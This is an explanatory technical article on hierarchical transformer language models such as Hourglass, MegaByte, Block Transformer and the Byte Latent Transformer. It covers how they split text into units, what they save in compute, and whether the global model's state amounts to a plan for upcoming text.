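# Hierarchical transformers with block- or sentence-level global modules

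## How a two-level language model works

A hierarchical transformer is a language model that processes text at two levels of detail. One network, the global model, processes groups of text (runs of bytes, blocks of a few tokens, or sometimes whole sentences) and treats each group as a single position. A second, usually smaller network, the local model, generates the individual bytes or tokens inside each group. An ordinary, or flat, transformer handles every token or byte at one level.

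Most designers of these systems wanted to save computation, but the split also raises the question of whether the global model's output contains a plan for the text to come. That output is an obvious place to look because the global model finishes its work on one stretch of text before the local model writes the next. A person could perhaps read such a plan before the words appear, but the output may be only a compressed record of the text so far.

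### Tokens, prediction and attention

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Developers train the network on the same prediction task, adjusting it to give higher probability to the words that actually come next in a very large body of text.

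A language model usually predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some models instead work on bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, and in English text it usually corresponds to a single letter. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a popular tokenizer averages about 4.57 bytes per token on English text, so a passage is more than four times as long in bytes as in tokens.

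Length matters because transformers use self-attention, which compares each position with every earlier one and mixes in information from those that match best. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. During generation, the program stores the vectors needed for later comparisons, called keys and values, in a key-value cache so that the network does not have to recompute them. *Block Transformer* (Ho, Bae and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of this cache at 512 kilobytes per token for the seven-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, sixteen texts of 2,048 tokens take up 16 gigabytes, more than the model's parameters, and the hardware must reread the whole cache for each new token.

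Researchers usually score a language model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability it gave to the tokens that occurred. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty was about the same as in an even choice among 20 tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens, so to compare models that split it differently, *From Characters to Tokens* (Dolga, Maystre and colleagues, 2025) converts perplexity to bits per byte. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the whole text's probability, divided by the text's length in bytes. A model that averages 4 bits per token, with tokens averaging 4 bytes, scores 1 bit per byte.

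### One sentence through the pipeline

If each word counts as one token, grouping the tokens in fours splits the sentence "The old dog slept while the rain fell on the tin roof" into three units: "The old dog slept", "while the rain fell" and "on the tin roof". Papers call a unit a patch when it consists of bytes and a block or chunk when it consists of tokens.

The next step turns each unit into one vector. The simplest method looks up a vector for each token and joins the four end to end, as Ho and colleagues do. Other methods average the vectors, or first run a small network over the text and keep only the vector at the unit's last position. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does the latter for bytes. The global model then runs over the three unit vectors as a flat transformer runs over tokens, with each unit attending to itself and to earlier units. Its output for a unit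 is the global state.

Suppose the global model produces a state for the unit "The old dog slept". The local model cannot use that state to predict the same four words, because in training it would learn to copy them from the state, and at generation time the words to copy would not exist yet. Designers therefore shift the states by one unit, so that each state helps predict the next unit. The first unit has no earlier state, so the local model uses a learned start vector instead.

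| Unit the local model writes | State it receives | Text behind that state |
|---|---|---|
| The old dog slept | learned start vector | none |
| while the rain fell | first global state | The old dog slept |
| on the tin roof | second global state | The old dog slept while the rain fell |

In symbols, let $x_{j,k}$ be token $k$ of unit $j$, with $B$ tokens to a unit and $J$ units in the text. The encoder $E$ makes a vector $v_j$ for each unit, the global model $G$ turns these into states $g_j$, and the local model supplies the probabilities $p_L$:

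$$v_j = E(x_{j,1},\dots,x_{j,B}), \qquad g_j = G(v_1,\dots,v_j)$$

$$p(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{J}\ \prod_{k=1}^{B} p_L\big(x_{j,k}\ \big|\ g_{j-1},\ x_{j,1},\dots,x_{j,k-1}\big)$$

Here $g_0$ is the start vector, and the index $j-1$ on the global state is the causal shift. The usual training loss is the average of $-\log p_L$ over all tokens, which is the same next-token loss that a flat model uses. It trains all three parts together.

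*Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model with groups of $k$ tokens needs a further shift of $k-1$ on top of the one-token shift that every transformer of this kind applies. A smaller shift leaks tokens the model has yet to predict. With only the ordinary shift, the first group in the example would contain an empty slot and "The old dog", so the model would predict "The" from a vector that already contains it. Three more empty slots push those words into the next group. *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023), a byte-level design, gets the same effect by putting one trainable padding patch at the front and dropping the last patch.

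Because of the shift, the first global state has no access to "while the rain fell", so any information it contains about those words is a prediction from "The old dog slept". The local model depends on that prediction to different degrees across the new unit. It must predict "while" from the global state alone, but when it predicts "fell" it can also use "while the rain".

The global model can't easily generate the whole unit at once. Yu and colleagues point out that a patch of $P$ bytes has $256^P$ possible values, which is over four billion for four bytes. Predicting each byte independently avoids this problem but can produce nonsense. A model that assigns equal probability to "cat" and "dog" would also give some probability to "cag" and "dot". Similarly, if the old dog might have slept "while the rain fell" or "until the bell rang", four independent word predictions could produce "until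 the rain rang".

Leaving out the fine level makes predictions much worse. On enwik8, a benchmark made from the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia, Nawrot and colleagues measured 1.460 bits per character (lower is better) for a version with no layers at the finest level, 1.171 with one such layer before the grouping and one after it, and 1.128 with two before and two after. Some of that gain comes from the extra computation. Because the local model can settle on one continuation as it writes, the global state does not have to choose between the rain and the bell. Anyone looking for a plan in the global state may therefore find both options still open.

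### What the grouping saves

A flat model reading 2,048 tokens makes about 2.1 million attention comparisons in each layer, if each token is paired with itself and every earlier token. Grouping the tokens into units of four gives the global model 512 positions, so each of its layers makes about 131,000 comparisons, one sixteenth as many. Each local layer adds only ten comparisons per unit, or 5,120 for the whole text. Together, one global layer and one local layer make less than a fifteenth as many comparisons as one flat layer.

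For a text of length $T$ and units of length $P$, Yu and colleagues give the attention cost as proportional to

$$\frac{T^2}{P^2} + TP,$$

where the first term is the global model and the second the local one. Longer units shrink the first and enlarge the second. Setting $P$ to the cube root of $T$ makes the total grow as $T^{4/3}$ instead of $T^2$. For a million bytes that means patches of 100 bytes, and about 200 million comparisons where a flat model would make a trillion.

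These ratios somewhat overstate the savings, because most of the arithmetic in large models happens outside attention. Yu and colleagues put the quadratic part of attention at 1.4 per cent of the operations in the GPT-3 architecture. Most operations are in the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, so grouping tokens in fours cuts their computation by a factor of four, not sixteen. Designers can use that saving to make the model larger. A global model with 400 million parameters that runs once every four tokens needs about as much computation per token as a flat model with 100 million.

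Memory traffic from reading the global model's cache during generation falls to a sixteenth because, as Ho and colleagues explain, the cache holds a quarter as many entries and the hardware reads it a quarter as often. A local model that attends only within its own unit needs almost no cache.

### The Hourglass transformer

Grouping was used in encoders before it was used in text generation. Early hierarchical transformers were encoders, networks that read a finished document to classify or represent it. They ran a small network over each part of the document and pooled the results into one vector per part. In 2020 the Funnel-Transformer shortened the sequence inside the network, again mainly for tasks such as classification. An encoder is given the whole text, so information leaking from later words does no harm.

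The Hourglass transformer (Nawrot et al., 2021) brought this shorten-then-lengthen design to text generation. Minixhofer and colleagues credit it with pioneering the design among autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right. It has three stacks of layers. The first processes every token, and the middle one processes the shortened sequence. An upsampling step then restores the sequence to full length, and the last stack processes every token again. A residual connection carries the first stack's output around the middle stack and adds it back in before the last.

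On enwik8, an Hourglass with 146 million parameters reached 0.98 bits per character, compared with 0.99 for a flat Transformer-XL with 277 million. In a smaller Hourglass, increasing the number of coarse-level layers from one to sixteen improved the score from 1.164 to 1.096.

Besides efficiency, Nawrot and colleagues wanted the model to form high-level representations of "words, entities, or even whole events". Their experiments measured prediction quality, speed and memory, none of which can show whether a shortened vector represents an event. One would equally expect the better scores if the middle layers were just a way to use more parameters with little extra computation.

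### How the text is cut into units

The designs that followed differ first in where a unit begins and ends. Fixed-length units are the simplest, but their boundaries don't depend on the text. The first six four-byte patches of the example sentence are "The ", "old ", "dog ", "slep", "t wh" and "ile ", and only the first three line up with words. Other designs set the boundaries by a rule, such as at spaces, at a tokenizer's divisions or where a small model's prediction of the next byte becomes uncertain, or learn them together with the rest of the network.

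*Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling* (Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues, 2022) compared these options in character-level models of about 41 million parameters. On all three English datasets, the models with boundaries at spaces or boundaries learned from a tokenizer predicted text best, ahead of both the flat model and the models with fixed groups. Models with boundaries at spikes in uncertainty, or with boundaries learned end to end, generally did worse than those using spaces or a tokenizer.

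Any rule for dividing text into units also has to work on unfinished text. A tokenizer may divide "civil aviatio" one way and then divide it differently once the "n" is added, so a model that is still writing the word can't rely on those divisions. Dolga and colleagues address this by adding an explicit end-of-unit marker that the local model predicts like any other symbol.

The size of a unit also affects how much text a forecast of the next unit would cover. In the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues, 8,192 bytes become 2,048 units at four bytes per unit, while ordinary tokenization at 4.57 bytes per token would give about 1,800 tokens. A global model over these units therefore takes about as many steps to cover the text as a flat token model, and its next unit is often less than a word. When the unit is a sentence, a forecast of even one step covers a good deal of text.

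### What reaches the local model besides the global state

In the equations above, the local model receives information about earlier units only through $g_{j-1}$. The Block Transformer of Ho and colleagues works this way. Many other designs include a bypass, a route by which fine-level information about earlier text reaches the local model without passing through the global model. In Hourglass, the last stack attends to every earlier token. Bolmo adds each byte's fine-level vector back in after the global model has run. In an optional version of MegaByte, the local model can also attend to the last few bytes of the previous patch.

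A small experiment in *TurboMamba* (Zhang, 2026) suggests how much performance a strict design may lose. The models had three million parameters, used blocks of four tokens, and trained for at most three minutes each. The global model was a recurrent network called Mamba-3. In the plain version, the first token of each block depended on the global state alone. Zhang then added direct access to the last token of the previous block, a correction to the output scores, and a running count of recent tokens to the local model. The average loss fell from 5.366 to 4.941, equivalent to a drop in perplexity from about 214 to about 140. Zhang tested the three additions only in combination, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from access to the previous token.

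A bypass both helps and hinders the search for plans in the global state. In a strict design, the global state has to carry details such as the last word written, which take up room and are easily mistaken for something more interesting. A bypass can carry those details instead. But good text from the local model is then weaker evidence about the global state, because the local model may have got what it needed through the bypass.

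### Whether the training loss touches the global state

Most of these systems have no separate training target for the global state. The only loss is on the tokens or bytes that the local model predicts, so the global state learns whatever improves those predictions. In a strict design, the final state $g_j$ goes only to the local model for unit $j+1$, so the loss does not directly favour putting information about unit $j+2$ into it. The loss can favour putting such information into the inner layers of the global model, because later units attend to them.

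A designer can instead add a loss on the state itself, for example by training it to match the vector of the next unit. This explicitly trains the state as a forecast, though one vector may be a poor target when the text could continue in several ways. Ho and colleagues tried squared-error and contrastive versions of this loss on their global model and found that they made performance worse. (A contrastive loss trains a vector to be closer to the right target than to wrong ones.)

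## What would count as a plan in the global model

The global model compresses hundreds or thousands of past tokens into a state vector that keeps only some of their content. To count as a plan in the full sense, the state would need four further properties.

- Forward content is information about text not yet written, beyond what simple cues such as the last token give. After "The old dog slept", the state might favour a clause about the weather more strongly than the word "slept" would on its own.
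- Commitment means that the system settles a choice the earlier text left open before it writes any word of the unit. In the example, it would settle whether the dog slept "while the rain fell" or "until the bell rang".
- Reach is how far past the next unit the information extends. A state with reach would already contain something about the tin roof before the local model wrote about the rain.
- Causal use means that the local model relies on the information, so that changing it in the state changes the text in a predictable way.

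### Why a record of the past can also be a forecast

A state can both compress earlier text and carry information about what comes next. Suppose a news report's opening line says that the events took place in Brazil. A state that still contains "Brazil" forty sentences later records that line and also makes Brazilian place names more likely in the next unit. Keeping a detail lowers the next-token loss only if it bears on later text, so a good predictor compresses selectively.

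The past also limits how much forward content a state can have. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, to BERT, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Processing cannot add information about a target, so BERT's vectors contain no more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself does. For a global state the same theorem gives

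$$I(g_j;\,U_{j+1}\mid R_j)\ \le\ I(U_{\le j};\,U_{j+1}\mid R_j),$$

where $U_{j+1}$ is the next unit, $U_{\le j}$ is all the text so far and $R_j$ is the last few tokens. The mutual information $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the average number of bits that $A$ reveals about $B$ to someone who already has $C$. The left-hand side measures forward content. It can be well above zero, as with "Brazil", but it cannot exceed what the full past reveals. The global model can only make that information easier to extract.

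### Choices that the past leaves open

If the condition is the whole past instead of the last few tokens, the information falls to zero. The global model computes $g_j$ from $U_{\le j}$ by a fixed calculation, so anyone who has the past can recompute the state and learns nothing new by looking at it:

$$I(g_j;\,U_{j+1}\mid U_{\le j}) = H(U_{j+1}\mid U_{\le j}) - H(U_{j+1}\mid U_{\le j},\,g_j) = 0.$$

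Here $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. The two entropies are equal because $g_j$ adds no information to $U_{\le j}$. If the past leaves both the rain and the bell possible, so does the state. The state may contain odds, even very uneven ones, but they are the same on every run from the same past. A choice that differs between runs can only arise when the program draws a token.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to make this argument about flat models. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number several turns later. Suppose the program always takes the highest-scoring token until that question and samples at random only for the answer. Every run then reaches the question in the same state. If one run answers 7 and another 3, the difference came from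 sampling, and neither run had its own number beforehand.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes twenty questions in a similar way. A dialogue agent gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking an object at the start, and may name a different object on another attempt. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this gets harder as the game goes on. A player with a fixed object makes one comparison per question, but a player without one must satisfy every earlier answer at once.

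A designer can get commitment by drawing a random variable before the writing starts and feeding it into the network. The state then depends on the draw as well as on the past, so it can contain information about the next unit that the past lacks. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) conditions a flat decoder on random variables of this kind, whose meaning the network learns without labels. The Decoder's article *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision-making* reports Fleuret's example of a program that writes film reviews. In a standard transformer, whether the review is favourable emerges only as the program chooses words. Some versions of the Large Concept Model, a hierarchical system that works on whole sentences, sample the vector of the next sentence.

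Even a meaningless random string can serve as the draw. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a random prefix before each training example in small tasks, such as finding new triangles in a memorised graph. The models produced varied, valid answers even when they always output the highest-scoring token. The researchers conjecture that working out one idea after a draw is easier than computing next-token odds averaged over many ideas.

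A deterministic decoding rule can also make the past determine the entire continuation. Greedy decoding does this by always taking the highest-scoring token. But the state still contains no more information than the past does, and the rule settles what the probabilities left open. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that restarting a greedy run from the middle always reproduces the same ending, so the agreement is not evidence of an early decision.

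They measured when a model's preference between two answers becomes stable. At each token before the answer appeared, they compared the log-probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no". They counted the preference as stable once it favoured the eventual answer with about 88 per cent confidence and did not flip afterwards. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer, depending on the task. The tasks asked questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, so the earlier text had already determined the correct answer. Early stability in such a task is forward content, but it doesn't show that the model resolved an open choice.

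### New York or Los Angeles

Suppose each word is one token, and the text so far makes "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely as the next unit. Four ways of producing that unit give different results.

| Procedure | Before the first word | Output | Information about the city beyond the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic state, tokens drawn in order | One state, giving odds of 50:50 | Each city half the time | 0 bits |
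| Sampled plan | A different state for each city | Each city half the time | 1 bit |
| Squared-error prediction | The midpoint of the two cities' vectors | Depends on the decoder, and may be neither city | 0 bits |
| Deterministic state, tokens drawn independently | One state, giving odds of 50:50 at each position | Each city a quarter of the time, a mismatched pair half the time | 0 bits |

Sampling tokens in order from a deterministic state produces each text with the same probability as sampling a plan first, so the output alone cannot show whether the system had committed to a city before writing the first word. With the deterministic state, the program chooses between "New York" and "Los Angeles" when it samples "New" or "Los", and the local model then gives the matching second word a probability of one.

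The squared-error case follows from a short calculation. If the two cities have vectors $a$ and $b$, the expected error of a prediction $v$ is

$$\tfrac12\lVert v-a\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert v-b\rVert^2.$$

The expected squared error is smallest at $v=(a+b)/2$, where it equals $\lVert a-b\rVert^2/4$. Predicting either city gives $\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2$, twice as much. A squared-error loss therefore favours the midpoint over either city, even though the midpoint may not correspond to any sensible text.

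Independent drawing mixes up the two cities just as it mixed up the rain and the bell. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, study this problem in diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once. Their own example is "New City", a mixture of "New York" and "Mexico City". For a model that writes a whole passage $Y$ in one step from a context $X$, they give a lower bound on the error, the conditional total correlation:

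$$C(Y\mid X)=\sum_i H(y_i\mid X)-H(Y\mid X).$$

In the two-cities case, each position has one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, which gives an error of $1+1-1=1$ bit. Training cannot remove this error, because it comes from the text and the procedure. When the odds are uneven, a mismatch can even be the most likely result. In an example from *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a model choosing between "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" is most likely to write "Harry Wars".

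Sampling a plan removes the problem. Once the sampled plan specifies New York, the words at both positions are certain and their total correlation is zero. *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018) introduced the Latent Transformer, which applies this principle to tasks such as translation. The model first predicts a short sequence of discrete codes, then generates all the words in parallel, each depending only on the codes and the source text.

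### How far ahead training pushes the state

A loss on the next unit does not directly require reach, though later losses may encourage it through attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways that useful information about later text could end up in earlier vectors. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that only later positions need. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later on. To tell the two apart, they trained some models "myopically", blocking the training signal from later losses to earlier positions.

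The first experiment used an artificial task in which some targets were sums of the sines of ten earlier numbers, so computing each sine in advance saved work. In one version, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 and myopic training reached 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. On natural language, the gap between ordinary and myopic training was small for a model of GPT-2's size, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but it was not negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

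This makes some reach plausible in a hierarchical model but does not guarantee it, because the final state may keep only part of what the global model's inner layers computed. In the artificial task, Wu and colleagues found that some intermediate results remained in the last layer even though the output did not need them. Such results could give a global state reach even if the local model does not use them.

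### Decodable information and working plans

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) defines planning operationally. A model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if researchers can decode information about content of that scale from its internal vectors before it generates that content. The paper acknowledges that a powerful probe may infer a plan from correlations when the model has none, and that a failure to decode does not prove that no plan exists. The definition covers forward content and some reach but does not require commitment or causal use, so a deterministic state can meet it.

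Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from it. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs the same token or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but neither task needs a plan. Hanna and Ameisen count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" should cause the model to write "an" before the noun.

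Rhyming couplets show that the objection matters in practice. In large models from three families, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. When they replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme at a substantial rate. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though it could also be decoded at the line break.

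To count as a plan, the global state must contain information about upcoming text, and that information must affect what the local model generates. These are separate requirements. The second is somewhat easier to meet in a strict hierarchical design, though even there the local model may use only part of the state.

### The tests and how they mislead

The easiest test compares the global state with the vectors the model uses for individual tokens and lists the nearest ones, as Ho and colleagues did for the Block Transformer. The result is easy to read but reveals little about a state that mixes several possibilities. If the odds favoured New York by only 51 to 49, the nearest token might still be "New", which would make the model look committed to New York. A nearby token may also reflect the last word read. The usual training loss doesn't require global states to resemble token vectors,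 so a list of unrelated words does not show that the state is empty.

Probes avoid this last problem because they learn where a property is stored. But a probe can also learn to do the prediction itself. Given a state that records only the topic "airports", it may correctly predict a city name because airports and cities occur together in its training data. Researchers therefore need to compare its score with a simple baseline. Ma and Rui did this on general text and found that probes predicting eight tokens ahead did about as well as guessing from overall token frequencies. A probe can also fail on new material even when the information is still there. Zhang and colleagues' probes predicted the coming answer accurately within each type of prompt but did worse on types they had not been trained on.

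A state can also be decoded into ordinary text. Pochinkov and colleagues did this in two ways, using a flat model's vectors at a paragraph break. In the first, they inserted the vectors into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank context and had it generate text. In the second, they trained a linear map from the vectors to a sentence embedding, which a separate decoder turned into text. Both methods produce readable passages, but the decoder is a language model that can generate fluent text from very little information, so a plausible paragraph may come more from the decoder than from the state. To measure this, the researchers also generated text from a blank context alone, and from a blank context plus the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. Text decoded from the states scored roughly as well as text generated from the first five tokens.

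Of these tests, only interventions address causal use, and their results depend heavily on what the researcher changes. In a strict hierarchical model, replacing the whole global state with one from another document will change the next unit even if the state only records the past, because the replacement contains the other document's record. A more informative experiment would alter only the part of the state that a probe links to, say, the city, and check whether the city changes while the grammar and topic stay the same.

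Strong changes can also disrupt a model without showing that it had a plan. Hanna and Ameisen controlled for this by amplifying randomly chosen features as well as those they had linked to the planned word. The random features did not improve the model's answers. Weak effects are also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues could shift a model's preference between "yes" and "no" by changing its internal vectors, but this did not reliably change the answer it wrote. The local model might also recover the original content through a bypass, if the design has one.

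All of these tests would benefit from a comparison with a flat model that has the same loss on the same text, examined at the same positions with the same probe. The loss should match because a better predictor will usually have more forward content, whatever its architecture. The vectors should also have a similar number of dimensions, since a larger vector gives the probe more features to use. If the flat model scores equally well, the forward content is real but is not due to the global level.

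The other comparison is with a baseline that sees only the last few tokens. If the text ends in "the mayor of New", almost any predictor will assign high probability to "York", so finding "York" in the global state with a probe is very weak evidence of a plan. The gap between the probe's score and the baseline's estimates $I(g_j;U_{j+1}\mid R_j)$ if both predict the next unit as well as their inputs allow and are scored by average log-probability. The same comparison for unit $j+2$ or $j+3$ would measure reach, which is how far ahead the global state helps prediction.

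Neither comparison tests for commitment. To test for it, a researcher would run the system many times from the same preceding text and check whether the state varies between runs and whether that variation predicts which city the local model writes.

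## Byte patches in MegaByte and the Byte Latent Transformer

MegaByte (2023) and the Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT (2024), both from Meta's research laboratory, apply the global and local split directly to bytes, without a tokenizer. MegaByte cuts text into patches of fixed length, while BLT starts a new patch wherever the next byte is hard to predict. In both, a patch is usually no longer than a word or two.

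### MegaByte's fixed patches

In their main experiments on text, Yu and colleagues used patches of eight bytes. A global transformer with 758 million parameters ran once per patch, and a local one with 262 million generated the bytes. The model splits the global state into eight slices, one for each byte of the next patch, and adds each slice to the local model's input for that byte. One could test whether the fifth slice already predicts the correct fifth byte before the local model has generated any of the patch, but Yu and colleagues report no such test.

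After training on 80 billion bytes, MegaByte scored 1.000 bits per byte on a collection of old books, compared with 1.057 for a flat byte-level transformer trained with the same compute. On computer code, the scores were 0.411 and 0.575. Some of that advantage may come from MegaByte's longer context, which was 8,192 bytes compared with the flat model's 1,024. In a longer run on the books, MegaByte had a word-level perplexity of 36.4 and the flat byte model 69.4, while the best published subword model had reached 26.5.

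Removing the global model doubled the loss on scientific papers, from 0.687 to 1.373 bits per byte. The local model clearly depends on the global model's state, though a state that only kept a good record of earlier text would be enough to explain this result. Removing the optional bypass to the previous patch did not raise the loss on the same papers (0.678).

MegaByte's predictions also get worse towards the end of each patch. Fixed boundaries can fall anywhere in a word, so the text itself should be about equally hard to predict at all eight positions. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the weaker local model, which the predictions rely on more as the patch goes on. The global state only covers bytes before the patch, and it evidently can't make up for the bytes the global model has not yet processed. Running the model twice, with the patches offset by half their length, and keeping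 only the predictions for the first half of each patch lowered the loss from 0.908 to 0.893.

Yu and colleagues compare patches to tokens and describe the local model as a map from a hidden state to a distribution over possible patches. On that view, the global state corresponds to the last hidden vector of a flat model, which the output layer turns into probabilities for the next token. The global state doesn't need to contain more of a plan than that vector does. They also found that the global model should have most of the parameters. Ho and colleagues later retested this split on subword tokens.

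### Entropy patching

With a fixed patch length, the global model uses as much computation for the last letters of a long word as for the first letter of an answer. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, give the example of the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first byte of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy. They wanted the global model to run before the "M" and a small model to predict the remaining letters.

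A separate byte-level language model with 100 million parameters locates the hard places. From the preceding bytes, it gives a probability $p_e$ to each of the 256 possible values $v$ of the next byte $x_i$. The entropy of that prediction is

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})\,\log_2 p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}).$$

The entropy $H(x_i)$ is zero when the small model assigns all the probability to one byte, 2 bits when four bytes are equally likely, and 8 bits when all 256 are. The simpler of two rules starts a new patch at $x_i$ if $H(x_i)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta_g$. The other starts one if the entropy has risen by more than $\theta_r$ since the previous byte, so that $H(x_i)-H(x_{i-1})>\theta_r$. Raising either threshold makes patches longer on average. Both rules depend only on earlier bytes, so they also work on text that is still being generated.

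Suppose the text so far is "The old " and the next bytes spell "dog slept". The entropies below are invented, and the threshold is 2 bits.

| Next byte | d | o | g | space | s | l | e | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Starts a patch | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The patches are "d", "og " and "slept". Many words could follow "The old ", and after "d" the word could still be "duck", so the entropy of each of the first two bytes exceeds the threshold. The second rule, with a jump threshold of 1 bit, gives "dog " and "slept" instead, because the entropy falls from "d" to "o".

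### From bytes to patches and back

BLT's local encoder first computes a vector for each byte by adding the byte's own embedding to embeddings for the runs of three to eight bytes that end at that byte. A hash function assigns each run to a row in a table of limited size, so the model doesn't need a separate entry for every possible run. A transformer layer then mixes in information from up to 512 preceding bytes, including those in earlier patches.

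The encoder makes one vector for each patch. It takes the largest value in each dimension across the vectors of the patch's bytes and uses the result as a query in cross-attention, where vectors from one sequence draw information from those of another. The query attends only to the bytes of that patch. The global model, built like the Llama 3 language model, runs over the patch vectors.

The local decoder reverses the process. In each of its layers, the byte vectors first query a global state and then attend to earlier bytes. According to *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), most bytes query the state of the previous patch, but the last byte of a patch queries the state of its own patch because it is used to predict the first byte of the next one. In the example, the decoder predicts the "s" of "slept" using the state for "og ", which the global model computed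 from all the text up to that point.

The decoder also has several ways to get at earlier text without the global state:

- Its starting vectors are the encoder's final byte vectors, which already contain information from the preceding 512 bytes.
- Those vectors include the embeddings of runs of up to eight bytes, nearly two average patches.
- Its own attention covers another window of 512 bytes, or more than a hundred patches.

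The decoder retrieves information from the global state and adds it to the byte vector through a residual connection, so the information from these three routes continues through every layer. The version of BLT that Kallini and colleagues describe starts the decoder from plain byte embeddings, which removes the first two routes but keeps the decoder's attention to earlier bytes.

The decoder does use the global state. In a one-billion-parameter BLT, letting every decoder layer query it, instead of only the first, lowered the loss from 0.861 to 0.846 bits per byte. But BLT has so much direct access to the text that it can write a coherent phrase the global state didn't specify.

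### Scaling and the best patch length

Pagnoni and colleagues compared BLT with flat subword models of one to eight billion parameters, each time giving BLT a global model of the same size and architecture as the subword model. When they trained each pair on the compute-optimal amount of data, BLT matched or beat the subword model. In a longer training run with eight billion parameters, BLT averaged 61.1 on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for the subword model. For this test, they lowered BLT's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which raised its scores but made the global model run more often. BLT was also much better at manipulating the letters inside words.

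Longer patches save compute, which developers can use for a larger global model. At about 2.1 billion operations per byte, they can run either a subword model with 3.9 billion parameters or a BLT model with 6.6 billion parameters and patches averaging eight bytes. The subword model performed better early in training. BLT overtook it at about a trillion bytes, 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount, and Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that still longer patches might be worthwhile in larger models.

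Limisiewicz and colleagues came to a different conclusion after training 988 BLT models with average patches of 1 to 12 bytes. For English, the best length was 3.69 bytes with a training budget of $10^{20}$ operations and 3.33 bytes with twenty times as much. They fit the best length $T^\star$ as a function of the budget $C$:

$$T^\star = \frac{T_0}{C^{\delta}}, \qquad \delta = 0.035,$$

where $T_0$ is a constant. The decline is slow, since a thousandfold increase in compute would shorten the best patch by about a fifth. The optimum appears to depend on how much information a patch holds. When the researchers diluted English by inserting dummy bytes, so that the same text took up twice as many bytes, the best length rose from 3.71 to 6.97.

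They also compared two models that both need about 2.1 billion operations per byte to run. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the model with 3.3 billion parameters and four-byte patches scored 70.6 per cent, and the one with 6.7 billion parameters and eight-byte patches scored 68.6 per cent.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem. If training takes three times as much compute per byte as running the model, the compute budget in this comparison covers about 320 billion bytes, well short of the trillion at which Pagnoni and colleagues' long-patch models pulled ahead. Limisiewicz and colleagues also left out the embeddings of byte runs, which may have disadvantaged longer patches.

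### What the state has to contain at a boundary

BLT's patches average about four bytes, so its training loss trains the final global state to help predict about one word, and often only part of one. With eight-byte patches, the state would help predict a word or two.

Entropy patching also makes patches long only where the next bytes are easy to predict. Pagnoni and colleagues show this with a sentence about the television series *Game of Thrones* that ends with the name of George R.R. Martin. The "G" is a patch by itself, and the next patch runs from "e" to the end of the name, so one global state covers 17 bytes. That state may well contain the whole name, which would be forward content reaching several words ahead, but the series title and the "G" were already enough to identify him.

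Where the text could plausibly continue in several ways, entropy is high and patches are short. The decoder chooses a continuation by sampling a byte, and the global model soon runs again with that byte in its input. For example, if "the old dog" could be followed by "slept" or "barked", sampling "s" or "b" decides between them, and BLT has no earlier step that commits it to a verb.

These boundaries reflect the uncertainty of the small entropy model, and the full model may predict the next bytes with much less uncertainty. For example, the small model might fail to predict the name of the composer of *The Magic Flute*. The small model has 100 million parameters and a window of 512 bytes, which makes it similar to a BLT decoder without a global state. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the coming bytes would therefore give a rough estimate of forward content, by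 indicating how much the global level adds beyond the recent text. Some of the difference would come from the decoder's own training and size.

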